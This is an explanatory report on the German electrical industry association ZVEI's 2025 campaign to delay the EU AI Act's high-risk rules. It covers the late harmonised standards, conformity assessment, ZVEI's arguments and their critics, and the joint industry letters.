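# ZVEI and the 2025 industry campaign to postpone the EU AI Act's high-risk rules

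## The AI Act's deadlines, the late standards and what ZVEI is

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Apart from outright bans, its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" AI systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. During 2025, many European companies and trade associations asked the EU to postpone the high-risk rules because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. ZVEI, the association of Germany's electrical and digital industry, was one of the groups behind this demand, known as "stop the clock".

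The association has 1,100 member companies and a staff of about 160, according to ZVEI's *Tasks and Objectives*. More than 5,000 specialists from those companies contribute their expertise, and some 400 committees work out joint positions for political debate in Germany, Europe and beyond. The electro and digital industry had a turnover of €225.1 billion in 2025 and employed about 873,000 people in Germany. It is the country's second-largest industrial branch and accounts for a tenth of industrial output, according to ZVEI's *German Electro and Digital Industry* (2026). The umbrella groups in this field are BDI for all German industry, Orgalim for Europe's technology manufacturers and DIGITALEUROPE for its digital companies.

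The industry has an interest in the AI Act because many of its products must already satisfy EU safety law before manufacturers may sell them, and the Act ties some of its strictest duties to that law. Industrial goods such as automation, energy technology and medical equipment account for 81% of the industry's products, consumer goods such as household appliances and lighting for 6%, and semiconductors for the rest.

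### Two routes into the high-risk category

An AI system can be high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives as examples software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates a person's credit. A system in one of these areas can still fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

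An AI system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Article 6(1) sets two conditions, both of which must hold. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated, to assess the product before it goes on sale. A hospital scanner with software that flags suspected tumours would normally meet both conditions. So would a machine's safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, since the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of such components.

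Many products never go through a notified body. Under Module A, the simplest assessment procedure in EU product law, the manufacturer checks its own product, compiles the technical file and declares that the product conforms. Some laws allow this only if the manufacturer has followed the relevant harmonised standards, which are European technical standards with a special legal status. The Radio Equipment Directive does so for some of its requirements. For high-risk AI in products under laws of this kind, Article 43(3) of the 2024 text allowed self-assessment only if the manufacturer had also applied harmonised standards, or a substitute from the Commission, covering the AI Act's own requirements. If an AI standard was missing, a company could therefore lose the right to assess its own product, as well as being left unsure how to comply.

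Annex I has two parts, and much of the later argument depended on the difference between them. Section A contains product laws that follow the EU's common model for product safety, the New Legislative Framework. In the 2024 text these included the laws on machinery, lifts, toys, radio equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres and medical devices. High-risk AI in those products must meet the AI Act's duties directly, alongside the product law. Section B contains older and more centralised regimes, mostly for transport, including cars, tractors, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment. The AI Act largely exempts these products, but the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it next writes detailed rules under each sector's own law.

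| Category | Examples | How the high-risk duties apply | Original start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III | Recruitment, credit scoring, exam scoring | Directly | 2 August 2026 |
| Annex I, Section A | Machinery, medical devices, radio equipment | Directly, alongside product safety law | 2 August 2027 |
| Annex I, Section B | Cars, aircraft, trains | Through the sector's own law | Depends on the sector's law |

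ZVEI's members are exposed mainly through Section A of Annex I, but it does not cover everything they make. Annex I does not list the Low Voltage Directive, which covers most mains-powered equipment, so falling under that directive does not make an ordinary appliance with some AI in it high-risk.

### How a harmonised standard comes about

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements are general. They do not specify how accurate a system must be or which tests would show that it is accurate enough. Under the New Legislative Framework, standards supply that detail.

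The process begins when the Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, which are made up of national standards organisations and are free to refuse. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

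JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC created in June 2021, then writes the drafts. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join through their national standards organisations. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and counsellors but do not draft, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. Once a draft is mature, the national organisations open it to public comment, a stage called the enquiry. A formal vote normally follows, and CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard.

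A published standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first assesses whether the standard covers the legal requirements it is meant to cover, using an annex that matches each clause to an article of the law. Once the standard is cited, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that it meets the requirements unless they can prove otherwise. The presumption applies only to requirements the standard covers, so following a standard on logging creates no presumption that a system meets the requirements on data quality.

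Companies do not have to use harmonised standards, but a provider that chooses its own method must show that the method satisfies the law. The Act also allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications" where proper standards are missing.

### The delay

The Commission made its first request for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, just under two years later. European standards take six years on average, which the Commission now wants to cut to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The timetable was very ambitious from the start, and the committee had to begin while the AI Act was still a proposal and its text was still changing.

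CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" to the Commission in September 2024. In April 2025 the two bodies told Euronews that work on the standards, by then due in August 2025, would run into 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The drafts still had to go through editing, assessment by the Commission, consultation and votes.

The Commission nevertheless wrote the deadline of 31 August 2025 into law in a new request dated 23 June 2025, which also aligned the assignment with the final text of the Act. The standards bodies had said two months earlier that they would miss that deadline. In September 2025, however, JTC 21's secretariat gave the new deadline as August 2026 in a presentation to national officials, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

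The same presentation gave three reasons for the delay. The standards are technically complex and the first of their kind. Businesses, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs from more than 20 countries need time to agree. The subject had also attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard.

Bitkom, another German trade association for the digital economy, put some of the blame on the Commission in *Status and challenges in the standardization of high-risk requirements* (2024). It complained that non-technical Commission representatives were influencing technical discussions and that some experts had become reluctant to speak openly. It also thought JTC 21 had too many poorly coordinated projects and should adopt more existing international standards.

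An international standard for managing AI in an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, has existed since 2023, but the European Commission says its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The June 2025 request therefore ruled out building on international standards unless they were compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. Some of the delay thus resulted from the choice to have standards that follow the law closely.

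In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version, on which work would start immediately after publication. This was a drawback for companies, which would receive a standard already under revision. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the committee also warned that the plan could undermine consensus.

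One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems for AI providers, has completed the process. It entered its enquiry on 30 October 2025 and went to a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, which gave it legal effect.

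All the other requested standards were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists the unfinished drafts, including those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment. EN 18286 mainly serves Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its own work. Companies still had no dedicated standard for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which the AI system itself must meet.

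The industry's complaint about timing was therefore factually correct. Under the original calendar, providers of Annex III systems would have had to follow the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, before any standard had been cited. A 2026 amending law postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

Companies outside the committee also could not follow the work. Bitkom pointed out in 2024 that only active participants could read the early drafts, which shut out most of the firms that the Act affects. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

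### Where "stop the clock" came from

The campaign took its slogan from EU law on corporate sustainability. On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed loosening two directives in that field. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive makes companies publish environmental and social information, and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive makes the largest ones look for and act on human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains.

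The Commission split its plan into two bills. One would change what companies had to do and how many had to do it, which was bound to take long negotiations. The other, soon nicknamed "stop the clock", only moved dates. The Parliament approved the dates-only bill under its urgent procedure on 3 April 2025. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 14 April, and Directive (EU) 2025/794 appeared in the Official Journal two days later. The whole process took seven weeks. Companies that had not yet begun to report gained two years, and the first group under the due diligence law gained one.

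The delay of the EU's sustainability rules was an attractive model for critics of the AI Act because it showed that the EU could postpone a major law within weeks, and that politicians who disagreed about a law's content could still agree to delay it. But the EU had delayed those rules mainly to save companies from preparing for duties it was about to cut back. The case for delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules rested on missing standards, and would have held even if nobody had wanted to change the rules.

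Many of those who wanted more time also wanted different rules. On 19 June 2025, two months after the sustainability directive passed, ZVEI's *Streamlining the AI Act* (2025) called for amendments to make the Act clearer, less bureaucratic and more practical for industrial AI. ZVEI also sought a 24-month postponement.

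## ZVEI's arguments for postponement and the objections to them

ZVEI wanted the 24 months to run from the publication of the harmonised standards, whenever that came. It made the proposal on 19 June 2025 in *Verschlankung des AI Acts*, the German original of its paper on streamlining the Act, and in *Cut and simplify* (2025), an English companion on EU digital law as a whole. It argued that companies could not prepare in time because the transition period was short and the standards were late. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies had the same problem. ZVEI called 24 months "realistic" for industry but did not explain how it arrived at the figure.

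### The 24-month formula

ZVEI wrote that the first standards should have been ready at the end of 2024 and that it expected them about two years late, which means the end of 2026. With another 24 months added, ZVEI's assumptions lead to a date at the end of 2028.

| | Annex III | Annex I, Section A |
|---|---|---|
| Original start of the duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Time with finished standards, as first planned | About 19 months | About 31 months |
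| Start under ZVEI's formula | End of 2028 | End of 2028 |
| Length of the postponement | About 29 months | About 17 months |

The formula would therefore have postponed the rules for recruitment or credit-scoring software a year longer than the rules for the machinery and medical devices that ZVEI's members make. Manufacturers of those products would also have had less time with finished standards than originally planned. Elsewhere in the same paper, ZVEI wrote that the dates should move in line with the delay of the standards, which would have meant August 2028 for Annex III and August 2029 for Annex I. ZVEI did not reconcile the two results.

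ZVEI also did not specify what would start the period it asked for. For the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, it asked for 36 months from the day the standards appear in the Official Journal. For the AI Act it referred only to "publication". EN 18286, the quality management standard, was cited in the Official Journal about two and a half months after it was published. Whether the period starts with the first standard or the last matters more, since a period that depended on the full set would still not have started in late October 2026.

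Other estimates of the time companies need start at 12 months. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) estimated that companies would effectively have about six months but needed 12 or more. BDI's *Digital Fitness Check* said that companies would depend on up to 35 standards and that implementing even one typically takes at least 12 months. Two years is plausible for a company that has to apply several standards at once, but neither estimate shows that companies need that long.

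In *AI-Act: Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, written on 14 June 2023 while the EU was still negotiating the law, ZVEI asked for a transition of at least 36 months. The Council then favoured 36 months, and the Commission and the Parliament 24. The final Act gave Annex I products, which concern ZVEI's members most, the 36 months it had requested. ZVEI also asked in 2023 for the standards to be published in the Official Journal no later than the day the duties began. By 2025 it wanted them two years before that day.

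ZVEI repeated the 24-month demand almost word for word on 21 July 2025 in *Potenzial Industrieller KI entfesseln, Doppelregulierung abbauen*, a paper on industrial AI, and again on 10 October in *Nationale Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung*, its comments on the German government's draft law for applying the Act.

### The queue for notified bodies

ZVEI also argued that without the AI standards, manufacturers would lose the right to assess their own products and would have to bring in notified bodies. Many would need them at the same time, shortly before the new duties begin, and notified bodies could hardly plan for the sudden rise in requests. Finished products would then have to wait for an assessment before going on sale.

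ZVEI had already made this argument about EU product law in general in *Ensure adequate transition periods* (2023). Its main example was radio equipment, for which new cybersecurity requirements were due to apply from August 2024. ZVEI warned of market disruption unless the EU extended the deadline or cited the standards in time.

The legal part of the argument is correct only for some systems. The 2024 text of the Act, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 43* page, sets different procedures for different kinds of system.

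| High-risk system | If AI standards exist and the provider applies them | If there are no AI standards or common specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, biometrics | Self-assessment or notified body | Notified body |
| Annex III, all other areas | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| Section A product whose law allows self-assessment only with standards | Self-assessment possible, if the provider also applies the product standards | Notified body |
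| Section A product whose law always requires a notified body | Notified body | Notified body |

ZVEI wrote without qualification that a notified body becomes compulsory when the standards are missing. That is true of biometric systems and some products under laws such as the Radio Equipment Directive, but not of software that sorts CVs or rates credit. If a product needs a notified body anyway, a missing standard does not change the procedure, though the assessment may take longer because the assessor has no agreed criteria. ZVEI did not estimate how many of its members' products would lose the option of self-assessment.

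The claim that notified bodies would be scarce has better support. In October 2025 Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the Act, as Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. The same month, ZVEI pointed out that the German draft law set no binding timetable for designating notified bodies. Based on experience with the EU's medical device rules, it thought that enough bodies were unlikely to be operating by the original dates. But such a shortage has a different cause from the delay of the standards, so tying the start date to the standards would help only if governments used the extra time to designate more bodies.

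As a fallback, ZVEI asked the EU to let manufacturers use Module A, the self-assessment procedure, until the standards were available. In ZVEI's view, this would preserve legal certainty and keep products on the market. It would have removed the queue for outside assessment without moving any deadline. It would also have removed a safeguard, because manufacturers with no standard to follow would have had no outside assessor to check their work. The duties would still have applied, and authorities could still have acted against an unsafe product after it went on sale.

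### The demand to take industrial products out of the Act

Besides postponement, ZVEI's main demand was that the EU exempt all products under Annex I, Section A from the AI Act and, where necessary, add AI requirements to each product law, without going beyond what the AI Act requires. Alternatively, ZVEI proposed moving the Section A laws into Section B. Under either option, a maker of machines or medical devices would deal with one law instead of two.

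The demand went well beyond ZVEI's position in 2023, when it supported a close link between the AI Act and the New Legislative Framework and asked for a narrower high-risk category. Under that proposal, a product would have been high-risk only if the AI directly affected the safety-relevant parts that made an outside assessment necessary.

ZVEI's best example of conflict between the laws was their definitions of "safety component", a term that helps to decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. Under the AI Act's 2024 definition, a component qualified if it performed a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The Machinery Regulation requires both, and covers only components that a company places on the market separately. Software that optimises the speed of a robot arm has no safety function, but a fault in it could injure a worker, so it could be a safety component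 under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. ZVEI wrote that many companies still did not know whether their products were high-risk, and that even finding out took considerable effort.

EU lawmakers later agreed with the criticism of the definition. The recitals of the 2026 amending law, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026), describe it as too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualify and say it risked making too many systems high-risk.

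ZVEI complained that the AI Act duplicated existing requirements for medical devices. Manufacturers already run a risk management system under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has a harmonised standard for this, EN ISO 14971. The AI Act also requires risk management, and companies must work out for themselves what it adds. ZVEI noted that a draft Commission document on how the two laws fit together contained about 40 questions but did not cover every open point. For radio equipment, the Commission had proposed an explanation in July 2024 and had not finished it almost a year later.

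These examples show that the two sets of rules were hard to combine. ZVEI also made a stronger claim, that the AI Act does little for health and safety because product law already protects both. BSI, a certification company that works as a notified body, disagreed. It said that assessments under the product laws do not fully address the testing of datasets, data governance, bias, logs and human oversight. BSI earns money from such assessments, but the recitals of the 2026 law likewise describe the Act as covering risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. They also point to provisions that let companies include the extra checks in their existing risk and quality management. ZVEI's claim also left out fundamental rights, which the Act protects alongside health and safety.

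The missing standards do not support an exemption, because the problem ends once the standards are available. An exemption would have made the postponement largely irrelevant to Section A products, since the Act's high-risk duties would no longer have applied to them directly.

ZVEI did not ask for a delay to the rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models such as those behind ChatGPT that can serve many purposes. It was concerned that a company adapting such a model for its own products might legally become a "provider", with duties it could hardly fulfil without inside knowledge of the model. ZVEI wanted the Commission to keep those duties with the original developers and to interpret the rules on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) practically. The company leaders who wrote to the Commission in July 2025 wanted a pause for general-purpose models as well, according to *Privacy,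 consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025).

### The survey and the cost figure

ZVEI supported its case with a survey of its member companies. In the June paper it reported that 85% said the Act in its current form did not increase competitiveness, 65% did not yet know how they would implement it, and 30% agreed that it increased legal certainty. ZVEI gave no sample size, date, response rate or question wording. It repeated the first two figures in July, again without describing the survey's method.

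Even taken at face value, the figures only partly support postponement. A company that thinks a law does not make it more competitive may not think the law harms it. The 65% figure is more relevant, because missing standards would be expected to cause uncertainty, but ZVEI did not report how many of these companies make high-risk systems. None of the published answers concerned postponement. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), an interview study that explains how the answers were coded and checked, found broadly positive views of the Act among stakeholders, including companies. Such interviews cannot show how common an opinion is, so they do not refute ZVEI's figures.

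ZVEI described the €300,000 cost figure differently from paper to paper. In June 2025 it wrote that, according to a Commission study, the conformity assessment of an AI product could cost more than €300,000. In October it put the cost of complying with the Act at up to €300,000 per high-risk system. ZVEI's May 2024 paper *Aus Fehlern lernen* attributes the figure to a 2021 study by Renda and colleagues for the Commission, and describes it as the average compliance cost, in the first year on the market, for a company with 50 employees that sells one AI product.

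As described, the sum is what a small company would spend on compliance as a whole, including the conformity assessment. The study also predates the final text of the Act by three years. A large manufacturer with an existing quality management system could build on that system. Postponement would have deferred the cost without removing it, although finished standards might have made compliance cheaper.

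### Objections to waiting for the standards

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so in principle the law could have applied without them. André, a Commission official, called standards "one way to comply with the requirements" in *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, and ZVEI itself insisted in 2023 that their use must stay voluntary. In 2025 ZVEI argued that standards are nonetheless hard to replace in practice, since some manufacturers cannot assess their own products without them and authorities also need them as a guide. Bitkom had added that companies might later have to make extensive and costly adjustments to meet the requirements. ZVEI's argument is convincing for products that manufacturers could no longer assess themselves. For most Annex III software, missing standards create more uncertainty and expense but no legal obstacle.

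The Commission could also have filled the gap with common specifications, but ZVEI was wary of them. In 2023 it rejected a plan to make them compulsory for fundamental rights and wanted the European standards bodies to keep the leading role.

Critics also held industry responsible for the delay in writing the standards. On 9 July 2025, 43 organisations and nine individuals, most of them academics, wrote to the Commission to oppose any postponement or reopening of the Act. The signatories of EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) included Amnesty International and the consumer organisation BEUC. They wrote that "industry actors are currently those mainly responsible for delaying" the standards.

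The letter names no company and describes no case of obstruction. Companies have a large part in the committees, but the committee's secretariat gave other reasons for the delay, and the Commission had set a very short timetable. Many companies that needed the standards had no part in writing them. ZVEI wrote in 2024 that companies, especially mid-sized ones, could spare fewer and fewer staff for committee work, and asked for tax relief to support that work. The OECD paper also reported unequal participation and influence in the committees. It is therefore hard to blame industry as a whole, though companies on the committees would have had less reason to hurry if their deadlines depended on the result.

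That incentive is one reason to object to a start date without a fixed limit. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights organisation, held a round table on the Act in Brussels on 22 September 2025. According to FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, civil society groups, EU institutions, standards organisations and human rights bodies attended. Some member states there supported suspending the high-risk duties because the standards were late, but wanted any pause to be "limited and targeted, as opposed to open-ended". CDT Europe did not name these states in its report, which Stieffatre summarised in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

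ZVEI's formula had no final date, so it did not meet this condition. ZVEI could reply that fixed dates had caused the problem, because the EU had set them before anyone knew when the standards would be ready. It wrote that only a deadline based on the standards' actual publication date would ensure that companies could bring AI products to market. A latest possible date would have met much of the objection, but ZVEI did not propose one. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, took a position between the two sides. In the opinion article *Don't abandon our values*, he and Zenner accepted that a few more months might be essential but opposed a long suspension.

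Delay could also reward governments and companies that had not prepared. CDT Europe described a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause leads member states to put off appointing their national authorities. In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025), 31 organisations made the same point on 23 September. They wrote that almost no member state had met its obligations by the deadline, and that governments feared their work would be wasted if the EU postponed or changed the Act. In the full text, published by epicenter.works, they warned that conformity assessment could not operate without the authorities that designate notified bodies. They agreed with ZVEI that preparation was lacking, but they wanted governments to catch up, while ZVEI saw it as a reason for more time.

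Companies could answer that they should not bear the consequences of public authorities' failures. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, made a similar point to Agence Europe in October 2025: "It's our fault if we're not ready". Postponement on these grounds would be fair to a manufacturer that cannot find a notified body, but it would not help a competitor that has already spent money on complying.

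Waiting does the most serious harm to the people the rules protect. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, a later protest against the changes to the Act, names biometric identification and AI in schools, both Annex III uses, as examples of systems from which people would lack timely protection. ZVEI's argument that existing safety law already protects people works for machinery and medical devices, which remain subject to that law, but not for these systems. In October 2025 ZVEI noted that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already imposes stricter duties on biometrics, the selection of staff and automated decisions about public benefits. But the GDPR governs the use of personal data and does not replace the AI Act's requirements on testing, accuracy and robustness. ZVEI could have avoided much of this objection by asking for a delay only for Annex I products.

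A delay can also have effects after it ends, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the recitals of the 2026 law, a company that has sold a single unit before that date may go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. A later start date therefore allows more systems to qualify for this exemption.

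## The joint letters and who signed them

ZVEI did not sign the campaign's best-known letter, in which company leaders asked the European Commission on 3 July 2025 for a two-year pause. The joint letters it signed that year went to ministries in Berlin. In March 2026 it joined 47 other associations in asking the European Parliament and the Council for a postponement.

| Date | Authors | Addressee | Delay requested | Rules covered | Did ZVEI sign? |
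|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | CCIA Europe | European leaders | Until the missing elements are in place | Duties not yet in force, including those for general-purpose AI | No |
| 3 July 2025 | Heads of companies and associations (50 names) | The Commission's president and three commissioners | Two years | High-risk and general-purpose AI | No |
| Reported 7 August 2025 | ZVEI, VDMA, VCI and a pharmaceutical association | Germany's digital minister | None known | EU digital rules in general | Yes |
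| 5 September 2025 | ZVEI, for a group of medical device associations | Germany's digital and health ministries | Longer transition, no length given | High-risk AI in medical devices | Yes |
| Undated, before August 2026 | European DIGITAL SME Alliance | The Commission's president and one commissioner | Until August 2027 at least, and six months after compliance tools are ready | High-risk AI | No signature known |
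| 12 March 2026 | DIGITALEUROPE and 47 other associations | Parliament and Council | A separate postponement law, no length given | The AI Act's upcoming deadlines | Yes |

### The letters to Berlin

In the summer of 2025, ZVEI, VDMA (the machinery makers' association), VCI (the chemical industry association) and the German Pharmaceutical Industry Association wrote jointly to Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister. They criticised EU digital regulation as excessive and warned of competitive disadvantages, according to Europe.Table's *Digital regulation* (2025). They wanted the Commission's planned omnibus, a bill that changes several laws at once, to suit industry.

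The letter does not appear to be public, and Europe.Table's summary mentions neither the AI Act nor a delay. ZVEI had been asking for a 24-month delay since June, but that does not show that the other three associations wanted the same. A week before the news report, ZVEI had registered a new lobbying aim with the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. The entry, ZVEI's *Rahmenbedingungen für Industrial AI verbessern* (2026), calls for removing products already covered by EU product law from the AI Act's scope, but does not mention postponement.

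On 5 September 2025, ZVEI sent more specific letters to the digital and health ministries on behalf of a group of medical device associations, which the text does not name. ZVEI's *AI Act und MDR/IVDR* (2025) concerns the notified bodies that assess medical devices and diagnostic tests under two EU regulations, the MDR and the IVDR. These bodies need a further designation before they can assess high-risk AI under the AI Act. The associations noted that designation under the medical device rules had taken much longer than expected, and they thought another full procedure would probably take longer than the AI Act's transition period.

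The associations asked Germany to press the Commission and the other member states for longer transition periods, without saying how much longer. If that could not happen quickly, they wanted a shorter designation procedure based on Article 29(4) of the Act, which lets a notified body reuse documents from its designation under another product law. Most notified bodies for medical devices already had a designation that covers software. The associations proposed using the existing codes for that expertise to list the same bodies for high-risk AI in NANDO, the EU's database of notified bodies. They warned that without one of these measures, innovative devices might stay off the market only because the bodies lacked the right designation. ZVEI's letter to the health ministry contains the same requests.

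Neither letter mentions the late technical standards. The associations were worried about a shortage of designated bodies, which finished standards would not have solved. Their second proposal addressed that shortage and would not have delayed the protection of patients. But a body that knows medical software may not know how to test for bias or assess training data.

Health technology associations had also approached the economics ministry on 18 July 2025, to ask for clarifications, not a delay. According to BVMed's *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der EU-Kommission zu Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* (2025), their requests included letting certain providers keep the right to self-assessment while standards are missing. The text does not name the associations, so it is not evidence that ZVEI took part. BVMed, which represents German medical technology companies, later adopted a demand for 24 more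 months, according to its *AI-Act für Medizinprodukte mit MDR verzahnen, MDR als lex specialis bestätigen* (2026).

### No known letter to the Commission

No 2025 letter from ZVEI to the Commission about the AI Act appears to be public. ZVEI may still have contacted the Commission, since it has an office in Brussels and wrote *Cut and simplify*, its position for the EU's digital omnibus, in English. The German lobby register cannot show whether it did, because it covers contacts with the Bundestag and the federal government. ZVEI's entry there on applying the Act in Germany, *Innovationsfreundliche Umsetzung des AI Acts* (2026), lists only one paper, from May 2024.

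Writing to the German government was an indirect way to influence EU law. Only the Commission can propose a change to the AI Act, and the Parliament and the Council must then agree to it. In the Council, most decisions need the support of 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany has the largest population, so its position matters. Its ministers can also lobby the Commission before it proposes a bill, as the medical device associations asked them to do.

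ZVEI spent about €5.7 million on lobbying in 2025 and employed the equivalent of 23 full-time staff for it, according to Lobbyregister's *ZVEI e.V* (2026). These figures cover all the subjects it lobbies on, from electricity taxes to wind power, and the register lists 103 legislative projects.

### The statement of March 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also contained other amendments. The delay had to become law before August 2026, so the Parliament and the Council would have to rush the other amendments too. On 16 February DIGITALEUROPE (2026) warned that this would force both institutions "to choose urgency over quality" and called for a separate bill.

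On 12 March, 48 associations made the same demand for a postponement in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). They wanted the Parliament and the Council to ask the Commission for a "targeted, standalone proposal" and adopt it as quickly as the EU had delayed its sustainability rules. They did not say how long the postponement should last. They also asked the EU to move products already covered by safety law from Section A to Section B of Annex I.

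A separate bill would have given companies the delay first and left more time to negotiate the move to Section B. BDI also wanted to split the proposal, because it thought the ordinary procedure would take too long. But fewer than five months remained before the August deadline, and the Commission would have had to write another bill first. The sustainability delay had taken seven weeks, so the plan was possible, but only if the institutions agreed almost at once.

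An early version, COCIR's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, has 45 signatories. Spain's Ametic, Poland's PIIT and the European rail association UNIFE signed only the later version. ZVEI, BDI, Bitkom and Orgalim signed both, while VDMA and VCI, which had written to Wildberger with ZVEI, signed neither. ACEA, the European carmakers' association, also signed. Cars and trains were already in Section B, so the proposed move would have made little difference to the main products of ACEA's and UNIFE's members.

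ZVEI signed another joint letter on 11 June 2026, according to its published list (ZVEI, 2026). That letter, COCIR's *Europe should not rush weak solutions and miss out on real simplification* (2026), went to the member states and concerned data and cybersecurity rules, so it was not part of the campaign to delay the high-risk duties.

### The wider campaign

CCIA Europe represents large, mainly American technology companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. On 26 June 2025, a week after ZVEI published its paper, the group asked European leaders to halt the Act's implementation until "all the missing elements are in place", Stieffatre reported for Agence Europe. The rules on general-purpose AI were due to apply five weeks later. Like ZVEI, CCIA Europe set no final date, but it did not ask for a fixed preparation period after the standards were ready.

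The company leaders' letter followed on 3 July, with the subject line "Stop the Clock". The EU AI Champions Initiative, which represents 110 companies, organised it, according to CGTN's *Top European companies urge European Commission to halt AI Act* (2025). It went to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and commissioners Henna Virkkunen, Stéphane Séjourné and Valdis Dombrovskis. The leaders wanted a two-year pause that also covered the rules for general-purpose AI, so that companies could prepare and the EU could simplify the rules further.

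News reports differ on the number of signatories. CGTN gives 44 company heads, while heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* gives 46 heads of companies, forums and associations. The full list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* has 50 names, four of them associations or initiatives. ZVEI is not on the list. Kroet's *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* names Siemens as a signatory, but the list has only Siemens Energy, a separate company. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which also signed, develop their own AI models, so they had a more direct interest in the rules on general-purpose AI than most ZVEI members.

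Six days later, the same three commissioners received the civil society letter against any delay, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*.

Bitkom and BDI set out their demands in position papers. In June 2025, Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* called for delaying the rules for high-risk systems under both annexes, and the fines, by at least 24 months. It also called for postponing the transparency duties in Article 50, which include labelling AI-generated content, and for deleting the Commission's power to adopt common specifications, which the Act provides as a substitute for missing standards. Bitkom thought common specifications discouraged companies from investing in standardisation, but deleting the power would have made companies even more dependent on the late standards.

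ZVEI is a member of BDI, but their positions differ. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, published on 15 July, BDI (2025) asked for 24 more months for the general-purpose rules too. For high-risk systems, it wanted at least 24 more months and a transition period linked to the standards. Elsewhere, it suggested postponing or easing digital laws in general until 36 months after the standards were available. If the standards were ready at the end of 2026, that period would last until the end of 2029, which is later than a 24-month delay would postpone the rules for either annex.

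BDI's and Bitkom's papers contain several nearly identical paragraphs on Annex I, so their agreement does not amount to two independent assessments. Bitkom's estimate that implementing a standard takes more than 12 months comes from a study published by the German AI Association, which signed the company leaders' letter.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, made a more modest request. In *Help Europe Lead in AI*, it asked von der Leyen and Virkkunen to delay the high-risk duties until August 2027 at the earliest, and until at least six months after the standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes were ready. A sandbox lets companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision. The alliance wrote that only one member state had a working sandbox and only eight had designated market surveillance authorities.

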